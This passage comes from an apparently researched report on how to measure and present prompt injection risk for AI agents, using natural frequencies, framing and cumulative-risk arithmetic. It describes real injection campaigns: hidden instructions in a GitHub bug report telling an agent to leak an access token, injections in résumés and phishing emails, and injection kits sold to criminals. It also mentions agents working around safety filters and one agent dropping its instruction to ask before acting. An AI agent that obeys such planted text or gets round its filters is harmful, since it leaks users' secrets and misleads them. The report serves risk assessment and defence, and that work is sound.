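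More than half of those attacks targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort, review or test contributions. One in five used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. A bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, for example, contained an invisible comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy a secret access token to a place where it could leak. Because the attacks were not random, exposure could be far below one in 3.3 million for a hobbyist and far above it for a well-known project.

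Résumés are much riskier for an agent to read than web pages. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. A recruiter whose agent reads 100 applications should expect about one to contain an injection. The paper calls 1% a conservative lower bound, but about one in seven of the detector's flags was wrong in validation, so 1% is a lower bound only if the detector missed more injections than it wrongly flagged. Even with a generous allowance for error, the rate is about a thousand times the rate for web pages. Applicants have an obvious reason to hide injections in their résumés, and they know that an employer's software may read them.

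There are reports of attacks through ordinary email, which matters most to many users, but no attack rate. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October. Each email had a malicious attachment for the reader and hidden text that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes criminals selling tools, from about $150 a month, that generate injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use such hidden text regularly or at large scale. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported a handful of confirmed victims.

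All three firms sell protection against such attacks, so they have little reason to play down the danger. That makes their reports that criminals have made limited use of these attacks more believable. The small number of confirmed victims is weaker evidence, because a user may never find out that someone hijacked her agent.

The larger counts have gaps too. The web archive leaves out most pages behind a login, including inboxes and much of social media. A malicious site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and show the archive's crawler a harmless page. Searching for set phrases misses attacks with other wording or in other languages. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar search on a month of GitHub posts, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, often from people discussing prompt injection. They searched for hidden text instead, which misses any attack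 written in visible text.

These studies also count pages, posts and résumés, but a user needs a rate per task. If an agent read 20 random web pages per task, the rate of 8 per million pages would mean that about 16 in 100,000 tasks met any injection, and very few of those injections would be attempts to steal anything. By that measure, the invented figure of 100 for the browsing agent is rather high. But agents follow search results and load advertisements rather than reading pages at random, and Proofpoint reports that criminals plan to put injections in advertisements.

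Papers can also differ in the unit they count. Nakibly and Babo give the web rate as roughly 13 per million pages. They appear to have divided all 15,387 injections by the 1.2 billion addresses, although some pages held several injections and some injections came from the other two sources.

### Why exposure changes

Past attack rates are a less reliable guide to current risk than past disease rates, because attackers respond to what they learn. Google points out that they weigh an attack's effort and expense against the likely gain. In the past, few criminals bothered with injections because they were difficult to write and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's orders reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to do the work cheaply. Proofpoint's researchers similarly speculate that attack numbers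 are low because criminals have too little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

If that is right, exposure could rise quickly without any change in the product. Harms would rise from 50 to 200 if the number of inbox tasks that met an attack rose from 5,000 to 20,000, even though the attack success rate stayed at 2%. An agent's popularity could itself increase exposure, since an attack that works on a widely used product has more potential victims. Exposure may also rise with the success rate, because criminals have more reason to target a product that is easy to hijack. Both might therefore fall if a developer improves its safeguards and rise if it falls behind.

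Some evidence suggests that injection attempts are becoming more common, but it is limited. Google repeated its scan of the web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish its starting number, and judged most of the attempts unsophisticated. On GitHub, hidden text addressed to agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new posts between June and September 2026. Much of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents, which grew fivefold, so it would be wrong to report that attacks had doubled.

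Developers also respond to new attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone, because attacks keep evolving. An estimate of exposure therefore needs a date, and an old one may be much too high or much too low.

Attacks can also reach many users at once, since sending an email to a million inboxes costs little more than sending it to one. A calendar invitation may need no action from the recipient. In an example from Proofpoint, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before she accepted it, and an agent summarising her week would read it there.

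A company especially needs to know whether an attack that works on one agent will work on the others. Suppose one malicious email reaches all 2,000 employees, each of whom has the same agent with a 2% attack success rate. If the attack succeeds or fails independently in each inbox, about 40 agents will follow its instructions. But the 2% could also mean that one such email in 50 works on every agent and the other 49 work on none. The company would then have a 98% chance of no damage and a 2% chance of losing control of all 2,000 agents at once. The average is 40 agents and each employee's risk is 2% in both cases, but a security team would prepare for them very differently.

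Reality is probably somewhere in between. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes attack strategies that worked across several tasks and model families. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Agents that share a model and a set-up are likely to share weaknesses, so a company can't treat the risks to its 2,000 agents as independent.

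### Do counts help people combine probabilities?

The table of invented numbers follows one group of 100,000 tasks from exposure to harm. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for writers of patient decision aids, gives an example from cancer screening. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colorectal cancer, and 15 of them test positive. Of the 9,970 people without it, 300 also test positive. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer, or just under 5%.

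The same facts are harder to follow as conditional probabilities: 0.3% of people have the cancer, 50% of those with it test positive, and 3% of those without it test positive. The guide's version in this format misprints the first figure as .003%, which is a hundred times too small. This error would be easier to spot in a count of people.

An agent's user faces a similar problem when a filter warns her about an email. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 emails contain an injection, and the filter flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 999 harmless emails, so only 90 of its 1,089 warnings, about 8%, will be correct. A user who knew only that the filter catches 90% of attacks might wrongly think that nearly every warning was real. After dozens of false alarms, she might wrongly conclude that the filter was useless.

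Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages. Their average score was 0.69 standard deviations higher with natural frequencies (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical reader of natural frequencies did better than about three quarters of the people who read percentages. The studies comparing these two formats all concerned diagnostic or screening tests, and none measured what people did afterwards.

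Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems, but most people still get them wrong. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of participants solved the problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given conditional probabilities. The participants included doctors and medical students.

Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same kind of problem in two formats. With natural frequencies, 36.2% correctly worked out how many people with a positive test had the infection, compared with 21.6% when the problem used odds and said that a positive test multiplies the odds of infection by eight. The trial did not test percentages, so it doesn't show how they compare with either format.

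When students got a question with natural frequencies wrong, their most common mistake was to answer with a conditional rate taken from the question, the share of infected people who test positive. Of the students whose errors the researchers could classify, 22% did this. Someone who reads a 2% attack success rate as a 2% chance of getting hacked makes a similar mistake.

Schulz and colleagues then asked about people who had tested positive twice. Only 4.9% of the students answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 10.6% with odds. To solve the problem, they had to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" into percentages and apply those to the counts from the first test. Of the 119 students who had answered the first question correctly, 12 also answered the second correctly.

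These problems are harder than the one an agent's user faces, because the students had to reason backwards from a test result to its cause. The user only has to work forwards from the chance of meeting an attack to the chance of harm. She may well do better than the students did, though nobody seems to have tested this with agents. The second question is still a reason not to publish three separate rates and leave readers to multiply them. Natural frequencies help most when the writer carries the count through to the last step, so that the reader only has to find the final figure, "50 in 100,000 tasks".

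### 2% of what?

People can also misunderstand a single number if they don't know its reference class, which is the group it describes. Trevena and colleagues give the example of a patient who hears that her "chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The doctor may mean that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes each year, but the patient may think she has a 10% chance over her whole life. In another example, a doctor says the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means 30% to 50% of patients, but some patients may expect problems in that share of their own sexual encounters.

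Readers can misunderstand "a 2% attack success rate" in the same way. It means that 2% of the attacks that reach the agent succeed, but readers may take it to mean 2% of users, tasks, emails or days. The correct reading is probably the least natural, because most people have no idea how many attacks reach their agent. A consumer who gives her agent ten tasks a day and reads the rate as 2% of tasks will expect a hijacking every five days. She may give up on the product, or conclude after a quiet month that the developer exaggerated. A company buyer who reads it as 2% of users will expect trouble for 40 of her 2,000 employees and may think that the other 1,960 are safe.

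Trevena and colleagues advise writers always to define the reference class and time period, whether they use a percentage or a frequency. For the invented inbox agent, a writer might say, "Out of every 100,000 tasks in which the agent reads mail from strangers, about 50 end with an attacker doing harm." This covers what the agent was doing and what counts as a bad outcome, but it would also need a date, since exposure changes. The advice rests on expert consensus, and the diabetes and fluoxetine examples don't show how many patients misunderstand in this way, but following the advice adds only a few words.

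### Splitting a risk by route

An attack can reach an agent through an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a document. A table showing the risk from each would help a user decide what to switch off, but it might also make the total risk look smaller.

The psychologists Karmarkar and Kupor found this in 13 experiments and named it the Unlikelihood Effect. In one, participants learned that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some were told that the whole 58% came from one kind of flea, while others were told that it was divided among seven kinds, with 8% from one, for example, and 10% from another. The second group judged infection less likely.

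Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments, ran six more, and found that a minority of participants caused much of the effect. Most people who saw the divided version gave answers near 58%, but a few gave very low ones, and some explained that they had averaged the percentages instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect.

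Making the total easier to grasp narrowed the gap between the groups but did not always close it. In the flea scenario, the gap fell from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23 when a pie chart accompanied the numbers, and to zero when participants first practised adding up a similar list. In a scenario with 21 routes and no stated total, the gap was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one. The effect appeared even with two routes. People judged an 86% chance of an allergic reaction less likely when it was presented as 46% from one pollen and 40% from another.

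A table of agent risks might not work the same way. The experiments used totals between 58% and 96%, while an agent's risk per task may be a small fraction of 1%, which readers might round down to zero in either format. Support theory, an older psychological account, usually predicts the opposite, that people find an outcome more likely when they see the different ways it could happen. A list that includes "a stranger's calendar invitation" could alert a user to a danger she had never considered.

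A table that breaks down harms by route should also give the total. Suppose the inbox agent's 50 harms in 100,000 tasks include 35 from emails, 10 from calendar invitations and 5 from attached documents. A reader who averages the three will think the risk is about 17 in 100,000. If the table has "50 in total" at the top, she has less reason to calculate anything and can still see that restricting email would help most.

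Adding up attack success rates for different kinds of work, as a reader might do with a table of harms, would not give any user's risk. Claude Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is an average weighted by how many cases of each kind the benchmark contains, so it applies to a user only if she meets attacks in the same proportions. For someone who uses the agent only to operate her computer, the relevant rate is the 4.1% for computer use.

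## Percentages, frequencies and the wording of a single rate

For a single attack success rate, "3 in 100" and "3%" seem to work about equally well. Natural frequencies help readers combine several probabilities, but a reader of a single rate has nothing to combine. Even so, a common piece of advice is that frequencies are clearer than percentages in general. Cochrane's standards for plain language summaries, for example, ask authors to give any numbers as frequencies, according to *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020). Other ways of giving the 3% rate, such as "1 in 33" or "97% of attacks failed", can change how large the risk seems.

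### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Most of the evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments published through 2020 on health numbers. Each study showed lay people the same information in at least two formats and measured their responses. The reviewers found 316 articles on probabilities and sorted them by what readers had to do, since judging one probability is a different task from comparing two or following a trend.

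*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of comprehension, meaning what readers can find, remember and calculate. *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how likely or worrying an event seems, what people intend to do about it, and which formats they trust and prefer.

One study can produce many findings. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, an editorial (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), describes a study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small figures). If the study measures recall, the ability to spot the best treatment and the choice of treatment, comparing the three pairs of formats on each outcome produces nine findings. Experts scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, then graded the evidence on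 each question. Strong evidence requires at least two credible findings that broadly agree. A single highly credible finding counts as weak evidence.

A "strong" grade therefore reflects agreement among studies rather than a large effect. The review also left out professional audiences, so it applies more directly to consumers than to company buyers or software developers. These effects may well run in the same direction for AI agents, because they have more to do with a number's format than its subject. Their size may differ, since a side effect rate describes a patient's own chance of harm, while an attack success rate doesn't tell users how likely they are to be harmed.

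### Percentages against rates per 100 or 1,000

The review includes six comparisons of percentages with rates such as 10 in 100. Five found no significant difference in how likely the event seemed. The sixth found that rates made an event seem less likely, but the rates were in a paragraph and the percentages in a table, so the layout may have caused the difference. Ancker and colleagues grade this as strong evidence that the two formats give the same impression. However, the five nonsignificant results can't rule out a small difference, and these studies didn't measure worry.

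Two formats can give the same impression even if one is easier to understand. The evidence conflicts on whether percentages or rates are easier. In one highly credible study, people were better at finding a number in a table about a drug when it was a percentage than when it was a rate per 1,000. Of three other findings on locating or remembering numbers, one favours percentages, one favours rates and one shows no difference. For calculations, three findings favour percentages, one favours rates and five show no difference. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for both kinds of task as insufficient.

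A writer could still find a single study to support either view. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* (Carey, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 210 Australian cancer patients. Of those who answered each question, 61% correctly matched a 30% chance with 3 in 10 and 65% matched 1 in 5 with 20%, but only 36% matched a 5% risk with 50 in 1,000. The researchers concluded that people understand small denominators better.

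The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion. Every patient answered the same three questions, which differed in more than their denominators. The 5% question also had two correct answers, and 76% of patients chose the other one, which said the risk was low but they were still at risk. Some may have ticked that answer and moved on. More worryingly, 22% of patients thought "1 in 5" meant 5%.

Buljan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 245 students and patients in Croatia. Each person read two Cochrane summaries that gave a treatment's benefits as percentages and its side effects as frequencies, or the reverse. The questions used the opposite format from the text, so someone who had read "4 out of 10" had to recognise 40%. People did about equally well with both formats. The side-effect data were almost eight times more likely if format made no difference than if it did, but the benefit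 data were only 1.6 times more likely, which is weak evidence. The trial's examples are also large, round numbers, such as 40% and 2 in 10, which most people find easier to understand than an attack success rate of 0.07%.

These results give a developer no good reason to replace "3%" with "3 in 100" or vice versa. She can choose based on other factors, such as how small the rate is and what other numbers will appear next to it.

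### The 1 in X effect

People tend to see a chance written as "1 in 10" as larger and more worrying than the same chance written as "10 in 100", although both are frequencies. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong, with 16 findings that show it and six that don't. They also find moderate evidence that the format affects what people intend to do, with two findings that show an effect and one that doesn't.

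People tend to judge a risk as higher when it is written as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100". *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2017) puts the average effect at 0.42 standard deviations, and estimates that about one in seven people who read "1 in 10" instead of "10 in 100" comes away with a higher estimate. The effect appears at different levels of education and skill with numbers, among pregnant women waiting for prenatal screening, and even for good outcomes such as winning a lottery. The 1 at the front seems to cause it, rather than the size of the second number, but psychologists don't yet know why.

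Sirota and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of four experiments in which people who read a chance in the form "1 in X" overestimated it, and did so more than people who read the equivalent rate (for example, "10 in 100" instead of "1 in 10"). Changing "2% of attacks succeed" to "1 in 50 attacks succeeds" would therefore probably make users' estimates less accurate, even if it also made users more careful.

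Designers who borrow from medicine are quite likely to use the "1 in X" format anyway. Sirota and colleagues asked 131 British family doctors how they would tell a pregnant patient about a risk, and the doctors chose this format 80% of the time, whether or not the patient was good with numbers. In the same study, it appeared in all of the 90 or so Spanish drug leaflets and was the most common numerical format on the website of Britain's National Health Service. Many of Carey and colleagues' patients got even "1 in 5" wrong, despite the format's reputation for being simple.

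### Rates below 1%

Many published rates for agents are below 1%, so writing them as percentages requires decimals. The review covers several of the difficulties that very small chances cause, but it doesn't sort its findings by the size of the chance, so it doesn't show which format is best for them.

In one large study of cancer risks, people remembered whole percentages best, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. They also trusted percentages with no decimals or only one the most, and risks written with more decimals seemed larger, though the increase wasn't steady. The evidence for all three results is graded weak because they come from the same study. They still suggest that a developer gains little by publishing "3.77%" rather than "4%" in a consumer summary.

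Rounding to a whole number doesn't work for the smallest rates. Claude Fable 5.1's 0.07% in the computer-use test would become 0%, even though two attacks succeeded. "7 in 10,000" avoids both the decimals and the misleading zero, but large denominators may be hard to remember too. In a small study, people recalled frequencies better when the denominator was 100 or 1,000 than when it was 5,000 or 10,000, mainly because they forgot the larger denominators. A user who remembers "7 in 10,000" as "7 in 1,000" overestimates the risk tenfold.

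It is also unclear whether "7 in 10,000" gives the same impression as "70 in 100,000". In two experiments, people's feelings about a risk depended more on the number of people affected than on the total, a tendency called denominator neglect. By that account, 70 should seem worse than 7. But most other studies found no difference in how likely the event seemed, and Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence as conflicting.

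The evidence for using the same denominator throughout is much better. Four findings show that people calculate more accurately when denominators match, so the evidence for this is graded strong. The evidence that people can pick the larger of two chances more easily from rates with the same denominator than from rates written as 1 in X is weaker, because two findings show this and two don't.

For example, Fable 5.1's attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark after one, ten and 15 attempts were 1, 7 and 10 in 1,000. Readers can see at once that the risk rises, and that it is seven times as high after ten attempts as after one. Written as "1 in X", the same rates are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 143 and 1 in 100. The second number in each rate falls as the risk rises, and readers have to divide to see how much the risk has grown.

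A table with both very small and fairly large rates needs the same denominator throughout, one that suits the smallest rate. In Fable 5.1's tests with added safeguards, 0.07% of attempts succeeded in computer use and 12.80% in coding against the stronger attacker. These are 7 and 1,280 per 10,000. "1,280 in 10,000" would be a clumsy way to give a single rate, but a hurried reader who sees "7 in 10,000" next to "13 in 100" could think the second risk is about twice the first, when it is about 180 times as large.

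### Showing only the successful attacks

An icon array usually shows 100 figures and colours the ones affected. Some designers leave out the unaffected figures, so a 4% chance becomes a row of four. Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that this makes the chance seem larger than it does with the full grid or with a number such as 4 in 100. The evidence on whether it also makes people more worried is mixed. One of the studies found that leaving out the unaffected figures has less effect on risk aversion as the chance gets larger, so it may matter most for the small rates that agent developers often report.

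A web page that lists only successful attacks may have a similar effect, even without pictures. Four successes out of 100 attempts would look the same there as four out of 100,000.

The full grid seems to do the reverse. In seven of 12 findings, people think a chance is smaller, or worry less about it, when they see a full grid instead of a number. The other five show no difference. The review grades this evidence as strong, which seems too high under its own rules because seven of 12 is not a large majority. Adding the grid to a rate per 100 or 1,000, instead of replacing the rate, hardly changes how likely or worrying the event seems, and the evidence for this is more consistent.

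Adding a grid of figures may help to correct the exaggeration caused by "1 in X". Three findings suggest that a grid makes the chance seem smaller or narrows the gap between "1 in X" and other ways of writing the rate, though two of them held only under certain conditions. A grid is hard to use for the smallest rates, however, because showing 0.07% would take 10,000 figures with seven of them coloured.

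People also remember grids of human figures better than grids of blocks. Human figures may not help with attack success rates, though, because each one would stand for an attack, and a reader could easily take four red figures to mean four users harmed.

*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found no strong evidence that animating a grid or letting users click on it works better than a still picture. Only 24 of the 181 graphics studies it covered had tested animation or interaction. In one of those, people who drew a graph of the risks themselves became worse at picking the best treatment.

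### Words such as "rare"

A developer might avoid numbers and call successful attacks "rare". European rules for drug labels define that word as a chance between 0.01% and 0.1%, but lay readers take it to mean a much higher chance. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. The pooled average was 10%, which is 100 times the top of the official range. Average readings of "common", officially between 1% and 10%, ranged from 34% to 71%.

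Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that the official words make side effects seem more likely and more worrying than the numbers they stand for. In eight of ten findings, the words also had a stronger effect than numbers on what people intended to do. For example, people were less willing to take a drug with "rare" side effects than one whose side effects occur in 0.1% of patients. A developer who chose "rare" to reassure users might frighten them instead.

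One study found that describing probabilities in words made low ones seem higher and high ones seem lower. If this holds for agents, a word could overstate an attack success rate of 0.05% and understate one of 57%, which would hide much of the difference between a well-protected product and a vulnerable one.

Andreadis and colleagues found that most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of 12 samples. This contradicts the assumption that readers dislike numbers, which leads some writers to use words instead. Among Carey and colleagues' patients, around 40% wanted both numbers and words, just under 30% wanted only words, and between 8% and 16%, depending on the topic, wanted only numbers.

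Giving both a word and a number satisfies more readers, but the results in the review conflict on whether the number corrects the impression that the word leaves. In one study, though, people were better at telling small differences in risk apart when a rate accompanied the word. Two agents with attack success rates of 4 and 5 in 1,000 might both be labelled "low risk", and readers would need the numbers to know which was lower.

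### Attacks that succeeded or attacks that failed

Framing is the choice between stating a fact as a success or as a failure. Anthropic's attack success rates and OpenAI's defender success rates use opposite frames, and OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* puts its prompt injection results under the heading "Robustness". *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content, a figure taken from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. In Anthropic's frame, the same result would be an attack success rate of 2.87%.

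OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the defender success rate of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as 96.23%. TechRepublic reported in August that 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are almost certainly the same result, reported once as the share of attacks that failed and once as the share that succeeded.

The difference between two results can also look larger or smaller depending on whether a report gives the share of attacks resisted or the share that succeeded. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which looks only slightly better than 97.13%. Given as attack success rates, the same results are 0.01% and 2.87%, which look very different, and the second is nearly 300 times the first.

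Some scores are even harder to interpret. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that two GPT-5.6 models scored 1.000 against known attacks delivered through connectors, the links between an agent and other services. Rounding to three decimal places could hide an attack success rate of almost 0.05% behind a score that looks like a guarantee. Proportions between 0 and 1 are also unfamiliar to many people. The family doctors in Sirota and colleagues' study chose them only 1.3% of the time.

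There is moderate evidence that framing changes the perceived risk of bad events, such as disease. Four findings show that the disease seems more likely when people read "10% get the disease" than when they read "90% don't", and four show no effect. For good events, such as a vaccine working, all 11 findings show that success seems more likely when the writer states the successes rather than the failures. A user may see a failed attack as a danger avoided or as a defence that worked, so it is unclear which set of findings better fits a robustness score. Both suggest that the score will make an agent seem safer than the matching attack success rate would.

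Framing also affects choices. People are less willing to accept a treatment when they read that 10% of patients have side effects than when they read that 90% don't. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong, but it consists of only a few findings, nearly all about what people said they would do rather than what they did.

The side effect studies are a better guide here than a classic problem that seems to suggest the opposite. In that problem, people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600. They are more likely to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. By analogy, a failure rate might make people more willing to take a chance on an agent. But someone deciding whether to use an agent doesn't face a certain loss if she declines. Like the people in the side effect studies, she is deciding whether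 to accept a product with a known drawback.

Buljan and colleagues found no effect of framing in their other trial. They gave 91 first-year medical students summaries saying either that a treatment worked for 4 out of 10 people or that it didn't work for 6 out of 10. The two groups understood the summaries about equally well and were about equally willing to use the treatments. The group that read about failures rated the treatments as slightly more effective, but the difference could easily be chance. These students were unusually good with numbers, with a median score of five out of five on a numeracy test, so many of them may have worked out the other frame for themselves.

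A writer can avoid choosing a frame by giving both: "Of every 1,000 attacks, 38 succeeded and 962 failed." The review has no graded evidence on whether this removes the framing effect, but giving both numbers spares readers the subtraction and gives them the same information about each company.

### One rate in six forms

The 3.77% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol can illustrate most of these effects. The table compares each form with the plain percentage and gives the review's grade for the evidence, all of which comes from health research.

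| Form | Likely effect on readers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "3.77% of attacks succeeded" | The point of comparison, though "4%" may be easier to remember | Weak |
| "38 in 1,000 attacks succeeded" | Success seems about as likely | Strong |
| "1 in 27 attacks succeeded" | Success seems more likely and more worrying | Strong |
| "96.23% of attacks failed" | Success seems less likely, and people are more willing to use the product | Moderate for likelihood, strong for willingness |
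| "Successful attacks are common" | Success seems much more likely and more worrying | Strong for the official drug-label words |
| Four red figures with no others | Success seems more likely, but worry may not change | Strong for likelihood |

All six are accurate, allowing for rounding and using the European definition of "common". A developer could therefore print the fourth on a product page while a company that sells protection against prompt injection prints the third.

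The grades don't show which form distorts the most, because a form can have a strong grade but a small effect, and no study has compared all six. The word "common" probably distorts the most. If users read it as patients do, they will think at least a third of attacks succeed, about nine times the true rate. The 1 in X effect is modest by comparison.

"38 in 1,000" works best in a table of several rates, because the others can share its denominator. For a single rate of this size, "4%" would do just as well. In both, the words "attacks" or "of attacks" matter at least as much as the choice between a percentage and a frequency, so a developer who shortens the sentence for a small screen should keep them.

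## Risk that adds up over repeated use

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each task, a user who gives it ten tasks every working day, or about 2,500 a year, has about a 92% chance of at least one failure over that time. The per-task chance sounds small whether it is stated as a percentage or a frequency.

### The chance of at least one failure

It's easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If each task has a chance p of failing, it has a chance 1 − p of going right. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row go right is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case, at least one task fails:

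Chance of at least one failure in n tasks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 2,500, the chance of a trouble-free year is 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one problem during the year is about 92%. The table gives the results for this rate and two lower ones.

| Chance of failure per task | At least one in a month (208 tasks) | At least one in a year (2,500 tasks) | At least one in ten years (25,000 tasks) | Average failures per year |
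|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 92% | almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 22% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 22% | 0.025 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of tasks. When the result is small, it is close to the chance of at least one failure (0.025 is 2.5%). When it is large, it is higher than that chance, because some users have several failures and others have none. For example, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 63% of users will have had at least one failure by the thousandth task, and 37% will have had none.

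Small differences in a rate can become large over time. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) gives the example of two drugs, one with a 1% risk of a harmful side effect each year and the other with a 3% risk. Over ten years, the risks are 10% and 26%. The invented browsing agent from earlier, with a 0.001% chance of harm per task, would have a 2.5% chance of harming its user within a year. The invented inbox agent, with a 0.05% chance per task, would have a 71% chance.

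At higher failure rates, the chance of at least one failure in a year no longer helps users choose between agents. An agent that fails 1% of tasks and one that fails 3% are both practically certain to fail at least once in a year of 2,500 tasks. The average number of failures still shows the difference, at 25 a year for the first agent and 75 for the second. The chance of at least one failure therefore suits rare, serious harms such as a leak, and the average number suits everyday mistakes.

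### Errors across the steps of one task

The same arithmetic applies within a task. Booking the flight to Lisbon might take 20 steps, such as entering the dates, choosing a fare and filling in the passenger's name. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of such bookings correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

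Most people would probably guess higher than 82%. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the chance that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their answer at or below the chance of the least likely event, and the group greatly overestimated the combined chance. Someone who makes this mistake about an agent will overestimate its chance of completing a long task.

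The 82% is only a rough guide. An agent that notices the wrong date on the payment page and goes back to fix it will do better. An agent may also do worse on a long task than its single-step results suggest. OpenClaw, for example, lost the instruction to ask before acting when it condensed its record of a conversation.

A reader should also check what a published rate counts before compounding it. A benchmark's failure rate for whole tasks already includes every step, so compounding it over 20 steps would count the same errors many times. A rate per response does need to be compounded to get the rate for a whole task. Anthropic reported an upper limit of 0.01% for the share of completions in which an agent worked around a safety filter. At that rate, about 3% of long tasks with 300 independent completions would include at least one such incident.

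### When the formula overstates the risk

Independence is a strong assumption, and the uneven results of the attack tests on Claude Fable 5.1 don't fit it. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario in the first coding test had independently had the average 9.26% chance of success, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios, but in nine scenarios none did.

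Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but much too high for many, because attacks succeed early on the easy targets and the hard ones remain.

The same thing can happen with ordinary failures. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of tasks on average, but all of the failures happen to the one user in ten whose invoices arrive in a format that the agent misreads. Those users see 1% of their tasks fail. If each user runs 2,500 tasks in a year, practically everyone in that group will have a failure and nobody else will. By the end of the year, 10% of users will have had at least one failure, rather than the 92% expected if everyone faced the same 0.1% rate.

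Whenever risk differs from user to user in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of users who will have a failure. The variation doesn't affect the average number of failures, which is 2.5 per user per year in both cases, although in the second case one user in ten has about 25 and the rest have none. A developer with records of real use could skip the formula and count how many users had at least one failure in a month.

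Giving up on an agent after its first serious failure doesn't change a user's chance of having had one. McCloy and colleagues get this wrong in an aside about Russian roulette. For a revolver with bullets in two of its six chambers, they put the chance of dying within three shots at 7 in 15, or 47%, because they count every possible sequence as equally likely. If the player spins the cylinder before each shot, the chance is 19 in 27, or 70%, even though the game ends with the first death.

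### An attacker's tries and a user's tasks

In an attack test, n is the number of times an attacker tries to hijack the agent, but when estimating a user's risk over a year, n is the number of tasks she gives it. The two are easy to confuse because both rates rise with repetition. A result of "1.0% within 15 attempts" doesn't mean that 1% of users will have trouble within 15 tasks.

The invented browsing agent meets an attack in one task in 1,000, and 2% of those attacks succeed. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.002% per task and about 5% over a year of 2,500 tasks. A user who applied the 2% rate to all 2,500 tasks, as if every task met an attack, would wrongly conclude that a hijacking was certain.

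A company that a criminal is targeting should look at how the attack success rate rises with repeated tries, and at how many tries its filters would allow before anyone noticed. A consumer whose agent only occasionally encounters a mass-produced injection should start from the number of tasks she gives it and how often those tasks expose it to an injection.

### How people add up risk

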